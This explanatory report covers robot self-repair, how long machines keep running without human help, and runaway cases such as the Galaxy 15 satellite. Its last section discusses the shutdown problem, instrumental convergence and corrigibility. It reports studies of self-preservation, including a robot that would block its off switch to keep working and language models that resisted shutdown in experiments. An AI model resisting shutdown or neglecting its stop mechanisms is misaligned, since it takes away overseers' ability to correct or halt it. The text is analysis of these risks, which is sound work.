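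In a robot made of several modules, the working modules can also supply what a damaged one lacks. EPFL's *Resource-sharing boosts robotic resilience* describes Mori3, a robot that the Swiss university built from four triangular modules. The researchers cut off the central module's battery power, sensing and wireless communication. Its neighbours supplied all three, and the robot still walked up to a barrier and squeezed underneath.

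Sharing only one or two of these resources did not solve the problem, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose each module needs power, sensing and communication, and each of these has a 5% chance of failing. If four modules share nothing, all 12 resources must work, and the chance of that is 0.95¹², or 54%. If the modules share two of the three, the third must still work in every module, so the robot's chance of working is about 0.95⁴, or 81%, and falls to 60% with ten modules. If they share all three, the robot fails only when every module loses the same resource, which is very unlikely and becomes even less likely as modules are added. Like Walker S2's second battery, this sharing also makes the robot harder to disable.

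Strictly speaking, none of this raises repair coverage, because the broken part stays broken and the other parts have to work harder. Mouret told Communications of the ACM that an injured robot could limp back to its base, like a person going to hospital for treatment, but would then need a proper repair.

### Healing materials

Some soft materials can close their own cuts. KEYi Robot's *What Is a Self-Repairing Robot?* distinguishes materials whose chemical bonds re-form from those that contain a separate healing agent. Some of these materials need heat to start healing, so a robot that uses them has to find the damage and warm it.

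In 2025 engineers at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln presented an artificial muscle that detects and seals its own punctures. Water pressure drives its top layer. The middle layer is a plastic that melts when heated, and the bottom layer is a soft skin containing droplets of liquid metal. A puncture pushes the droplets together, which creates an electrical connection. The controller detects the connection and sends more current through it, and the heat melts the plastic, which seals the hole. Another burst of current then breaks the connection so that the skin can detect the next puncture.

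This is real repair, and it includes detecting the damage. But it works for punctures in soft plastic, whereas most of a factory humanoid is metal gears, copper windings and circuit boards. For now, healing materials would help mainly with soft grippers and outer coverings.

### Replacing parts

In 2019, University of Tokyo researchers taught a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, to perform the simplest mechanical repair, tightening a screw, on itself, as Ackerman (2019) reports in *Japanese Researchers Teaching Robots to Repair Themselves*. They gave the robot design files showing where all its screws were. It could turn a conveniently placed screw by rotating its wrist, but other screws needed an Allen wrench, which it had to release and regrasp after each short turn, according to Robotics and Innovation. The robot used the same skill to screw a hook onto itself for carrying a bag.

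Finding the loose screw was harder. The PR2 could detect that its pose didn't match its digital model, which suggested that something had come loose, but it couldn't identify which screw. It could check its screws from time to time, or a person could point to the right one. Boing Boing (2019) also quotes a warning that most robots, like most people, can comfortably reach only some parts of their own bodies.

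A second robot can reach parts that a robot can't reach on itself. In the ALOHA Unleashed project, researchers from Stanford University and Google DeepMind trained pairs of robot arms to tie shoelaces and hang up shirts. The arms also replaced another robot's gripper without a person guiding them, New Atlas reports. Outside the laboratory, the best-known repair robot is Dextre, which does work on the outside of the International Space Station that would otherwise require a spacewalk. In 2014 it replaced a faulty camera on the arm that normally carries it to its jobs, but operators on the ground guided it.

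Data centres would be a good place for robots to swap parts, because the machines stand in identical racks and many components slide out. The nearest published example is from manufacturing. NVIDIA describes two-armed robots that use Skild AI's software to assemble its Blackwell computer systems with the manufacturer Foxconn. In one demonstration, a robot installed a metal bar that distributes power, fitted a small block and fastened 16 screws, adapting when something disturbed the work.

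Assembly involves most of the handiwork a repair would need, but it is easier because every part on a production line is new and in its expected place. A repair robot has to identify the failed component, disconnect it without damaging the parts around it, and cope with problems such as a stripped screw or a misrouted cable. The successes so far involve parts that are easy to reach and fit in a known position, much like the battery packs that some humanoids now change for themselves.

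### Robot Metabolism

Lipson, who helped build the 2006 robot, has since worked on a more radical approach. In *Robot metabolism*, a paper from his laboratory at Columbia University, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025) argue that robots can grow and heal in an open-ended way only if they are made of a few kinds of simple module. A robot could then shed a broken module and pick up another.

The Truss Link is a bar-shaped robot module that extends from 28 to 43 centimetres. It weighs 280 grams and carries two small motors, batteries, a microcontroller and a Wi-Fi antenna. Each end holds a freely turning magnetic ball. When two ends come close, the balls rotate until they attract each other, so links can join at a wide range of angles without lining up precisely. Separating them takes a pull of about 13.7 newtons, roughly the weight of five links. A link detaches by contracting fully, which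 draws the magnets back inside their shells.

Wyder and colleagues set two conditions for a process to count as "robot metabolism". First, the robot must grow using only its own abilities, and only other robots made of the same components may physically help it. Second, it may take in only energy and material, and the material must come as robots or robot parts that add no new types of component.

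The main experiment took place on a sloping, carpeted track 3.9 metres long:

1. Six separate links started at the top. A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards.
2. Three links joined into a triangle and the other three into a three-pointed star. Both shapes can steer around obstacles.
3. The triangle attached itself to the star, forming a diamond with a tail.
4. The diamond crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded up until its tail met its tip. This made a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces, which moves by toppling over.
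5. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick.

The walking stick raised the tetrahedron's speed down a 10-degree slope by 66.5%, from about 11 centimetres a minute to about 18. The gain came entirely from quicker steps, which took 16 seconds instead of 36 but covered about a quarter less ground. The robot also became erratic because it tended to turn away from the slope. These speeds exclude stretches of video where a robot got stuck or left the track.

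The links assembled more reliably in some steps than in others, and folding into a tetrahedron was the hardest step. Wyder and colleagues spent 37 attempts adjusting the track while the operator learned the controls, and after the last adjustment the first success came on the sixth try. They also tested whether a finished tetrahedron could build another by reaching down through a slot and lifting a flat arrangement of links into shape. They needed 61 trials to find a workable set-up, after which the tetrahedron succeeded in three of ten attempts. The usual causes of failure were operator error, low batteries and bad Wi-Fi.

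Wyder and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations of links moving at random for 20 minutes to find out how often the shapes would form by chance. A triangle and a star existed at the same time in 9.2% of the runs. The diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3%, helped by starting positions that made it likely, and the tetrahedron never appeared. They nevertheless conclude that Truss Links could "grow" on their own even if the links acted randomly. That may be true given enough time, but the absence of a tetrahedron in 2,000 runs only means that the chance of one forming in a given run is probably below 0.15%, and it could be far lower.

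The same paper includes two tests of repair. In the first, the researchers had robots crawl off a 30-centimetre ledge, which broke them apart at the magnets. A triangle, a star and a diamond each rejoined, but several other attempts failed, some with links rolling away down the ramp. In the second, the tetrahedron replaced the link it used as a walking stick. Links contract and let go when their batteries run low, which Wyder and colleagues compare to programmed cell death. The tetrahedron attached itself to a fresh link, the old one dropped off and rolled downhill, and the robot then toppled over twice and picked up the replacement. This took about seven minutes.

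The operator had triggered the dead link's shutdown in this test, so the link could still let go of its neighbours. A link with a jammed motor couldn't pull its magnets back, so its neighbours would have to release it. The robot also didn't repair anything inside a link, even though connectors and motor shafts sometimes came loose with use.

The experiment also depended heavily on people. They built the links, at more than $200 each in materials, and charged the batteries. An operator with a keyboard chose the movements or started preprogrammed ones. Both conditions for robot metabolism permit this, since they restrict physical help and types of material but not who makes the decisions. The slopes, the ledge and the obstacle were already in the right places, and the replacement link was within reach. The links are on the fourth rung of the ladder of dependence because people still have to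 make them.

Even so, the design has an advantage over most humanoids, because a robot made from one kind of part needs only one kind of spare and one repair procedure. But its structures are weak. Adding links adds weight faster than the magnets add strength, and structures with more than four connectors at one point tend to fail. Modular robots may find their first serious use in space, where loads are small and repair crews are expensive. In June 2026, Harbin Institute of Technology's *SME Team Makes New Leap in Self-Repair of Space Modular Robots* (2026) announced a design for swarms that tolerate faults by rearranging their modules while they assemble large structures in orbit.

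### How often do humanoids break down?

The range of repairs robots can do matters more for a robot that breaks every week than for one that breaks every five years. Humanoid makers publish little about how often their robots break.

The most detailed account comes from Figure, an American company that tested its Figure 02 robot at a BMW factory in South Carolina. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robot ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts. Its hardware failed most often in the forearm, where three directions of movement, electronics and a lot of heat are packed into a small space. For Figure 03, the company removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist.

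Figure describes the failures as "minimal" without giving a number. It says its target was zero human interventions per shift, but not how close the robot came. The 1,250 hours amount to only 125 of Figure's ten-hour shifts, or 52 days of continuous running. In April 2025, BMW told Fortune (2025) that a single Figure robot was doing one limited job in live production.

Agility has more experience. Its Digit robots have logged over 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026), which draws on the company's filing to investors. Agility assumes that a Digit 5 will last five years, or 36,500 hours at the 20 hours a day the company is aiming for. This is a forecast, since all the Digits so far have together worked less than two such lifetimes. A customer who buys a Digit for about $200,000 would also pay roughly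 $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. The filing doesn't separate the two, but together they come to 18% of the purchase price each year, so Agility doesn't seem to expect Digit to maintain itself.

Better figures may come from Agility, which became a publicly traded company in November 2026. Black (2026), in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*, expects the company's quarterly reports to discuss mechanical problems.

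Joints are a weak point. Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The Economist, reports that humanoids need more durable components for everyday work, and that Reflex Robotics is trying to build joints that last 20 million bends. A joint that bends once every three seconds would reach that number in just under two years of continuous work.

Older research robots were much more fragile. Boston Dynamics said that when it was filming two of its earlier Atlas robots doing parkour, there was about an even chance that both would get through a day without a repair. If the two broke down independently, each needed a repair about every three and a half days. The most likely cause was broken bolts in the legs. Vaulting over beams is a harsh test, though, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a robot that carries boxes would need repair.

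Industrial arms, at the other extreme, average 40,000 to 100,000 hours between failures, according to manufacturers' claims listed by The Robot Report. These are averages across many arms, so any one arm may fail sooner. At 40,000 hours, a factory with 100 arms running continuously should expect a failure about every 17 days. Gears, bearings and other metal parts still break, so even these arms, the most reliable robots in industry, depend on a service network. The manufacturer FANUC, for example, will order a replacement and send a technician before a part fails.

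Humanoids are starting to get such networks too. In September 2026, the Japanese company GMO unveiled a van, decorated like an ambulance, that takes an engineer to broken humanoids (Ghoshal, 2026, *Japan's first robot ambulance works the 9-1-1 lines for humanoids*).

### What still needs people

No manufacturer appears to publish how much of a humanoid's repair work robots can do, so the best available guide is a list of the repairs robots have done and those left to people.

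| Part or job | What robots have done | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | Humanoids swap whole packs | Make the cells and replace worn-out packs |
| Screws | A PR2 tightened those it could reach | Tighten the rest, and sometimes point out the loose one |
| Grippers | Robot arms replaced another robot's gripper | Make the new gripper |
| Motors and gearboxes | Controllers compensate for a weak or locked joint | Remove and replace them |
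| Circuit boards and chips | Robot arms assembled new computer systems | Find and replace faulty boards, and make the chips |
| Rare faults | Software detects that the robot is not moving as predicted | Find the cause |

Motors and gearboxes matter most for a walking robot, because they wear out and sit deep inside the limbs. To replace its own knee, a humanoid would have to support itself without that leg, open the joint, disconnect the cables, fit a heavy new part and recalibrate it. Replacing a forearm would be harder, since the robot would lose one of the hands it needs for the job. A second humanoid would remove most of these difficulties, so robots will probably learn to repair each other before they can do major repairs on themselves. People who want a robot to wear out would then have to keep it away from other robots as well as technicians.

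Manufacturers could make repairs much easier by building limbs that detach as readily as a battery pack. The robot would then need to find only the faulty limb, rather than the faulty bearing, and could send the whole limb away for repair. Manufacturers have a good commercial reason to build robots this way, because human technicians would also finish repairs sooner.

Robots may get better at diagnosing faults sooner than they get better at physically repairing them. Current AI models are good at reading error logs and manuals, and a fleet operator can compare thousands of hours of records from identical machines. Rare faults are harder to diagnose because there may be no earlier case to compare them with, and the logs may not contain the evidence. For example, a cable that loses contact only when the arm is warm and fully extended can look like a failing sensor or a software bug. To find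 the cause, somebody has to bend the cable and measure it, or swap parts until the fault goes away.

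## How long does a machine keep running once people stop helping it or lose command of it?

A robot's persistence time is how long it keeps working after people stop helping it. This depends on how much energy it can reach, how often it breaks, and how much of the damage it can repair. A robot that can fix nine faults out of ten still stops at the tenth if nobody helps. No humanoid maker appears to publish a figure for persistence time. A simple model can illustrate the scale, but its inputs are round numbers rather than measurements.

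### A simple model

Run time is stored energy divided by average power. For a robot that changes its own batteries, the stored energy includes every charged battery it can reach. Suppose each set lasts four hours, and somebody cuts the power to a station that holds ten charged sets. Counting the set it is carrying, the robot has about 44 hours left. These are working hours, and a robot that switches itself off between jobs could spread them over weeks. A motionless robot may therefore still have plenty of charge. If the station keeps its grid power, energy no longer limits the robot, and it runs until something breaks.

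Engineers often assume that failures happen at random at some rate λ. *Resilient Coverage* (2019), which is about planning how teams of robots monitor an area, uses this assumption for failures of all kinds, from drained batteries to dead processors. If λ is constant, the chance that a robot is still working after time t is e^(−λt), and the average time to failure is 1/λ.

Now suppose the robot's repair coverage is c. Only the failures it can't repair stop it, and they happen at the lower rate μ = λ(1 − c), so the mean persistence time is 1/(λ(1 − c)).

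Some parts also wear out, however good the robot is at repairs. Suppose its battery lasts eight hours per charge and wears out after 3,000 charges, and nobody supplies another. The robot can then run for at most L = 24,000 hours. It stops at L or at its first unrepairable failure, whichever comes sooner, and the mean persistence time becomes (1 − e^(−μL))/μ. The table assumes that the robot runs continuously and has a failure every 500 hours.

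| Repair coverage | Mean persistence time | With the 24,000-hour wear limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 hours (three weeks) | The same |
| 0.9 | 5,000 hours (seven months) | Almost the same |
| 0.99 | 50,000 hours (5.7 years) | 19,000 hours (2.2 years) |
| 1 | Unlimited | 24,000 hours (2.7 years) |

Most of the gain in persistence time comes from the last few percentage points of coverage. Raising coverage from 98% to 99% doubles the persistence time, because it halves the share of failures that stop the robot. But those two figures are hard to tell apart. To show with 95% confidence that its coverage is at least 99%, a robot would have to deal with about 300 failures in a row without help. At one failure per 500 hours, that would take 150,000 hours of running, more than twice what all of Agility's Digits have logged with customers, so for now any claim that a humanoid could last for years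 on its own is a guess.

A sufficiently reliable robot can also last for years without repairing anything. An industrial arm that fails once in 40,000 hours, the low end of manufacturers' claims, would run for 4.6 years on average. In the model, making a robot ten times as reliable has the same effect as raising its repair coverage from zero to 90%.

Some robots also run much longer than average, which matters to anyone waiting for a whole fleet to wear out. Among 100 robots that can't repair themselves, the average robot stops after three weeks, but the last one runs for about 15 weeks on average.

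The model probably overstates the longer times because it assumes that repairs are instant and perfect, that spare parts never run out, and that an old robot breaks no more often than a new one. The wear limit may be too low for a robot with several sets of batteries. Eleven four-hour sets, used in turn and charged 3,000 times each, would provide 132,000 hours of power, or about 15 years, though lithium cells also age even when they aren't being used.

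### Robots that strip one another for parts

Robots that receive no deliveries can still get spare parts by taking apart broken robots in their fleet. Ten identical robots have ten left knees, ten right forearms and so on. If they can swap parts freely, the number of complete robots they can assemble equals the number of working copies of the scarcest part. The fleet therefore lasts until all copies of one part have failed, even if many other parts still work.

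A group of robots can keep running much longer if they can repair themselves with parts from one another. Suppose there are ten robots, each with ten essential parts that last 5,000 hours on average, so that a running robot breaks down about every 500 hours. Only one robot runs at a time, while the others stay switched off and don't age. If nobody can repair a broken robot, the group lasts 5,000 hours in total, or seven months. If the robots can swap parts, it lasts about 28,700 hours, or a little over three years.

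Ten copies of a part last 50,000 hours on average, but the fleet usually stops sooner because one of the ten kinds of part runs out early. One weak kind of part would shorten the fleet's life much more. Forearms, for example, failed most often in Figure's factory trial. If they lasted only 1,000 hours, the fleet would stop after about 10,000 hours at most, even if its legs still worked.

A robot that can't replace its own knee needs a working partner to do it, so a pair of robots can keep each other going only until one breaks while the other is awaiting repair. Faster repairs make this less likely. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), on long-term living in space, considers two robots that each fail once in five years on average. Both would be out of action at once about every 2,300 years if a repair took 48 hours, and about every 18,000 years if it took six.

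Two humanoids that each fail every 500 hours would both be broken at the same time about every three and a half months if repairs take 48 hours, and about every 2.4 years if repairs take six. These figures come from the formula 2λ²τ, where λ is each robot's failure rate and τ is the repair time. The robots would also need parts for each repair.

All of these calculations assume that robots fail independently. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) calculates that if four maintenance robots each work 95% of the time, at least two will be working 99.95% of the time. It calls this figure optimistic because robots that share software, tool storage, rails and power can fail together.

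To guard against this, the same paper proposes layers of backup. Rails, winches and towing points still work without local power. Fixed arms repair the mobile robots, which bring parts to the arms. Each group has a complete spare robot or equivalent spare modules, and a visiting spacecraft can replace all the robots at once. People step in only after everything else has failed.

A fleet built this way would be very hard to stop by withholding help. Designers of orbital data centres worry about shared software and power, but in an ordinary fleet these give people a way to stop all the robots at once.

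### How long service robots have lasted

Real robots have kept running for weeks rather than years. *The STRANDS Project* (2016) describes mobile robots that worked in security and care settings, and it counts a deployment as long-term only if the robot runs continuously for at least several weeks. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* (2018) gives the project's longest uninterrupted run as 28 days. A robot from Willow Garage, a Californian robotics company, ran for 13 days.

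*Sobi* (2021) describes a guide robot that patrolled indoors for 16 days, covered 66.6 kilometres and charged itself between trips. Its monitoring software checked for failed components and restored them individually. But the robot travelled for only about five and a half hours per weekday, so the test put little wear on its motors.

These results roughly match the three weeks in the table, but that may be a coincidence. They include the best runs rather than average ones, and they come from older robots that didn't have to balance on two legs.

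A log of how often people had to help would be more informative, because a robot that needs help once a day has a persistence time of about a day. Operators have good reason to reduce how often robots need help. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* calculates that helping 100 robots once a day each would take 50 staff hours a day at half an hour per visit, or 8.3 hours at five minutes per visit.

### Galaxy 15

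The best-documented case of a machine that kept running after its owner lost command of it is Galaxy 15, a satellite that relayed television to North America for the company Intelsat. It was in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where satellites circle at the same rate as the Earth turns and so appear to stay still in the sky.

On April 5, 2010, the satellite Galaxy 15 stopped responding to commands. According to *AMOS Galaxy 15 Satellite Observations and Analysis* (Hall, 2011), its transmitters still worked, its solar panels still turned to follow the Sun, and it kept facing the Earth. But it needed commands from the ground to hold its position, so it began to drift east towards other satellites. *Software Glitch Blamed for Turning Satellite Into Space Zombie* reports that Intelsat blamed an electrostatic discharge that had disrupted the onboard software.

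The drift mattered because Galaxy 15 was still rebroadcasting signals on frequencies its neighbours also used. Intelsat sent it between 150,000 and 200,000 commands without success. *Attempt to Shut Down Zombie Satellite Galaxy 15 Fails* reports that on May 3 Intelsat transmitted stronger signals for about half an hour, intended to make the satellite's power system malfunction and shut down the payload, the equipment that relays broadcasts. The attempt failed, and Intelsat could not safely repeat it as Galaxy 15 approached its first neighbour, AMC-11, because such strong signals could harm other spacecraft.

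Intelsat could still wait for Galaxy 15 to lose power. The satellite controlled its direction with reaction wheels, which spin inside it and turn its body one way when they speed up the other way. The faint pressure of sunlight keeps pushing a satellite off balance, and the wheels absorb this by storing momentum until they saturate, meaning they can't absorb any more. Ground controllers normally command manoeuvres to unload the wheels before that happens. Without those commands, the satellite would eventually turn away from the Sun and drain its batteries. The Space Review's *Dealing with Galaxy 15* (2010) called this the "failsafe option".

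Galaxy 15 got its power from sunlight but still depended on people for one piece of routine maintenance. It kept running for as long as its wheels could keep its solar panels pointed at the sun.

Intelsat had trouble predicting when that would end. In May it expected the satellite to lose its orientation in late July or early August, and it later changed this to late August or early September, but both periods passed without this happening. Clark (2010), in *Galaxy 15 'zombiesat' still alive after expected off date*, reports that the forecasts were inexact because engineers were receiving no data from the satellite. De Selding (2010), in *Runaway Zombie Satellite Galaxy 15 Continues to Pose Interference Threat*, explains that the wheels had been saturating more slowly because the satellite regularly passed through the Earth's shadow. Intelsat next predicted a date between November 28 and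 December 29.

The wheels saturated on December 17. The satellite lost its lock on the Earth and soon had too little power for its payload, which shut down. Hall explains that the batteries took another six days to drain, probably because the wheels were saturated for only half of each daily orbit and the panels could partly recharge the batteries during the other half. On December 23 the charge fell low enough to reset the command unit, and the satellite began to accept commands again.

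The flat battery therefore stopped the satellite and fixed the fault. This was partly planned. Intelsat said the reset worked as designed (*'Zombie' Satellite Comes Back to Life*), and months earlier it had told regulators that a loss of power might reboot the command system (TV Technology, *The Galaxy 15 Saga Continues*).

By then, Intelsat and other operators had carried out fifteen manoeuvres to avoid interference. For example, when Galaxy 15 passed Galaxy 13, Intelsat lowered Galaxy 13's reception threshold so that customers could send it signals too weak for Galaxy 15 to rebroadcast, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Zombie satellite forces other spacecraft to get out of its way*. Employees spent thousands of hours on the problem, but Next TV's *Intelsat Regains Control Of Galaxy 15 'Zombie' Satellite* puts the operational cost at less than $1 million. Intelsat was fortunate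 to have a spare satellite in orbit and cooperative competitors. Even so, the US aviation authority lost a navigation service in Alaska when Galaxy 15 drifted too far to provide it.

Intelsat and the manufacturer, Orbital Sciences, then wrote three software patches, mainly to keep the satellite responsive after a similar discharge and to shut down its payload automatically if it went 21 days without receiving specific commands from the ground. The 2010 broadcasts lasted 256 days. A timer like this would have ended them around April 26, almost four weeks before Galaxy 15 reached AMC-11.

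A real failure tested the timer in 2022. Intelsat lost command of Galaxy 15 on August 10, regained it on August 14 and lost it again the next day. According to Via Satellite's *Intelsat Loses Command of Galaxy 15 Satellite* (2022), the company blamed space weather for locking up both units of the baseband electronics, which handle commands. The patches had not kept the satellite responsive, but the payload shut off on August 31.

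Accounts differ on what switched the payload off. Via Satellite (2022) credits Intelsat's engineers, while Seradata's *Galaxy 15 payload shuts itself down* (2022) says the shutdown was automatic. The timer seems more likely. Data Center Dynamics' *Intelsat loses control of broadcast satellite after geomagnetic storm* (2022) quotes a filing in which Intelsat predicted that the payload would switch itself off on August 31 if no command got through. That is exactly 21 days after the first loss of command, so the brief recovery on August 14 apparently did not restart the countdown.

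Galaxy 15 kept drifting after the timer stopped its broadcasts, so it could still get in the way of other satellites. Rainbow (2022) reported that it was about to pass through their positions, and that Intelsat was working with their operators to avoid collisions.

Intelsat seems to have eventually regained command of Galaxy 15. McDowell, who catalogues satellites, lists June 1, 2023 as the date its service ended. *Orbital elements of GALAXY 15* shows it making 0.9894 orbits a day in May 2025, which puts it nearly 380 kilometres above the geostationary ring. Operators retire satellites to orbits at about that height, and a satellite would not drift that high without firing its thrusters.

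### Runaway aircraft

An aircraft that burns fuel comes down within hours, whether or not anybody can command it. On August 16, 1956, the US Navy launched an uncrewed F6F-5K Hellcat, a converted Second World War fighter, from Point Mugu in California as a target for missile tests. It stopped responding to its controllers and turned towards Los Angeles instead of flying out over the Pacific as planned.

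The Navy called for help, and two Air Force jets took off to shoot down the Hellcat. According to the X-Hunters, two researchers who later found the wreck, a design fault kept the jets' automatic system from firing the rockets during turns, and the Hellcat was turning almost constantly. The crews switched to firing by hand, but the Air Force had removed their gun sights a month earlier. They fired all 208 of their rockets and missed every time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Battle of Palmdale'*.

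The rockets started brush fires that took 500 firefighters two days to control, and fragments flew into houses in Palmdale. Nobody was hurt. The Hellcat then ran low on fuel, spiralled down and cut some power lines before crashing in empty desert east of the town. The attempt to stop the aircraft did far more damage than the aircraft itself. It was partly luck that the crash did so little damage, because nobody chose where the fuel would run out, and the Hellcat had earlier been heading for a large city.

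Sometimes waiting for the fuel to run out takes too long. On September 13, 2009, US controllers lost command of an armed MQ-9 Reaper drone over Afghanistan, and a crewed aircraft brought it down before it could leave the country's airspace, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* adds that the drone was heading for Tajikistan and that a fighter's missile knocked out its engine. The controllers regained command at the last minute and steered it into a mountainside. On December 15, 2025, Turkey sent F-16s to shoot down an out-of-control drone approaching from the Black Sea, according to AFP's *Turkey says out-of-control drone shot down coming from Black Sea* (2025).

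An aircraft that loses contact with its operators can still fly a long way before it runs out of fuel. In 2017, soldiers at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, lost contact with a Shadow, a 450-pound reconnaissance drone. They searched for it and concluded that it had probably crashed nearby. Nine days after it disappeared, a hiker found it in a tree in Colorado, about 600 miles away, according to CBS News' *Army drone missing from Arizona found in Colorado*. The Shadow can fly for eight or nine hours, so it could have covered that distance at around 70 miles per hour.

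A runaway humanoid would be easier to find. With a battery that lasts two hours of walking, it could get about ten kilometres away at a person's normal pace, unless it found somewhere to recharge.

Solar aircraft have no such limit. AALTO's *Zephyr sets world record for longest continuous flight* (2025) reports that Airbus's Zephyr stayed up for more than 67 days in a flight that ended on April 28, 2025, beating its own 2022 record. If an aircraft like this lost its command link but could still steer and manage its power, it might stay in the air for weeks.

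## Would a robot that can keep itself running have a reason to resist being switched off?

The satellite Galaxy 15 kept broadcasting for months after its owner lost command of it, but it was not programmed to try to stay on. A machine with a motive to stay on would be harder to shut down, because it could use its abilities to prevent people from doing so.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as an example of a system that doesn't pose this problem. MuZero presumably has no information about the people who could shut it down, and no way to interfere with them. In an online post of the same name, Thornley separates the means to resist shutdown from the motive, and concentrates on motive because denying capable machines the means would be difficult and costly. Robots need limbs and knowledge of the world to be useful, and both could help them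 resist. So could the ability to charge and repair themselves and to keep running for a long time. These abilities don't give a robot a motive by themselves, but a robot that charges itself needs some rule that makes it stay powered.

### The basic cycle

McFarland and Spier (1997), in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*, described the life of a self-charging robot as a cycle of working, finding fuel and refuelling. Wawerla (2010), in *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots*, describes this "basic cycle" as a loop on a graph of the robot's energy and the money it earns for its owner. Working raises the money and lowers the energy. Searching for a charger only lowers the energy. Charging raises the energy but may cost money. The robot can keep going as long as its energy stays above zero, but if it ends each cycle with slightly less energy than it started with,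 it will eventually run out. Melhuish and colleagues, who built the fly-powered EcoBot-II, expected a self-sufficient robot to interrupt its mission when it came across food, such as a fallen apple.

McFarland and Spier's robots chose between work and charging by scoring each activity. The robot multiplied a deficit (how much it lacked) by a cue (how strongly its sensors picked up an opportunity), then did whichever activity scored higher. For example, a robot with an energy deficit of 0.8 and a weak charger cue of 0.3 scores 0.24 for charging. If its work deficit is 0.4 and its work cue is 0.5, work scores 0.20, so the robot goes to charge.

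The rule fails when no charger is in sight, because the cue is then zero and charging scores zero however empty the battery is. Spier fixed this with an "ambient cue", a small value that never drops to zero. In effect, this gives the robot a standing priority on power. Without it, a robot could work until its battery went flat.

Nothing in this rule refers to an off switch, so a robot that follows it has no reason to guard one. The robot can still act against things that use up its power supply. Wawerla describes an arena in Brussels, designed by Luc Steels with McFarland, where robots shared a fixed flow of electricity with boxes that had lamps on top. When a robot bumped into a box, the box drew less power for a while, which left more for the robots. The robots' controllers were a few rules that adjusted wheel speeds.

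A robot can also work out for itself how much priority to give charging. *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour* (Wawerla and Vaughan, 2008) considers a robot whose work is worth less the later it is done. The paper shows that the robot should either stop work when it has just enough energy left to reach the charger or keep working until its battery runs out.

Let R be the value of the first shift, T the length in minutes of a full cycle of work, travel and charging, and β the factor by which the value of work is multiplied each minute. A robot that recharges forever earns R(1 + β^T + β^2T + …) = R/(1 − β^T). A robot that works until its battery is flat earns R plus a small bonus, because it spends the energy for the trip home on work. Suppose a shift lasts an hour, charging takes an hour, the trip takes ten minutes each way, and driving uses half as much power as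 working. Running flat then adds five minutes of work. This is better than recharging only if work loses half its value in less than about 29 minutes, as it might in a rescue.

Wawerla and Vaughan point out that the robot and its owner are both indifferent to how long the robot lasts. It recharges only because it can then do more work. But being switched off means it does less work. If work loses half its value with each week of delay, a robot that can't recharge loses at most one shift of work when somebody switches it off, while one that can recharge loses the equivalent of about 104. If the robot counted only the value of its work, and its designers gave it a way to block the switch, it would block it. The ability to recharge doesn't create this motive, but makes it much stronger in a robot that plans this way.

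### Why most goals favour staying on

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro generalised this point. He argued that self-preservation is an instrumental goal for agents, meaning systems that choose actions to reach goals. An instrumental goal is one that an agent adopts because it helps with almost any other. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." An agent can adopt this goal without a fear of death or a built-in survival instinct.

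Alexander Turner and colleagues put the argument in mathematical form in 2021. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes one of their examples, in which an agent can enter the room on its left, enter the one on its right, or shut down. It still has choices after entering either room, but once shut down it stays off. Suppose, as a simplification, that a patient agent can end up in any of ten states, one of which is "off", and that each is equally likely to be the best one for its goal. Then it has reason to avoid shutdown in nine cases out of ten, and that share rises as the number of states it can reach grows. Turner and colleagues concluded that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could.

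The argument's weak point is the assumption that all goals are equally likely. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended the argument to trained agents in 2023 by assuming that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that would have produced the best behaviour in training. Behaviour in training then gives no evidence of how the agent will act in situations it has never met. Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that modern AI systems don't learn like this. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one.

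Thorstad also points out that an agent can have several goals. Staying on may help a robot deliver parts, but the robot may also give weight to what people want, which can count against staying on. The instrumental argument therefore needs a claim about what else the agent values and how much.

These objections seem right, but they don't settle the matter for robots. Training can also generalise in ways we don't want. If a robot earns credit only for finished jobs, it loses credit whenever it is interrupted in training, and it may learn that interruptions are bad. Thorstad also asks only whether AI systems would resist being switched off when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. He expects even sceptics to accept that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, as language models have in a few experiments. Resistance can be a serious problem without leading to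 catastrophe, for example if a humanoid ignores a stop order while standing on somebody's foot.

### What corrigibility requires

In 2015 Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong set out what they wanted from an AI system instead. Thorstad lists their four conditions for a corrigible agent:

- It tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
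- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

The last two conditions matter most for robots that maintain themselves. A robot can work with a broken receiver for its wireless stop button, so a repair program that ranks faults by how much they disrupt the robot's work would fix the receiver last. A robot that swaps in new modules could also end up with parts that don't respond to the old stop signal, without anyone having intended it.

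Soares and his co-authors tried to meet the first condition by adjusting the agent's utility function, the formula that scores how good each outcome is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reports that the best this achieved was an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such an agent has no reason to either tamper with the switch or protect it.

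### The off-switch game

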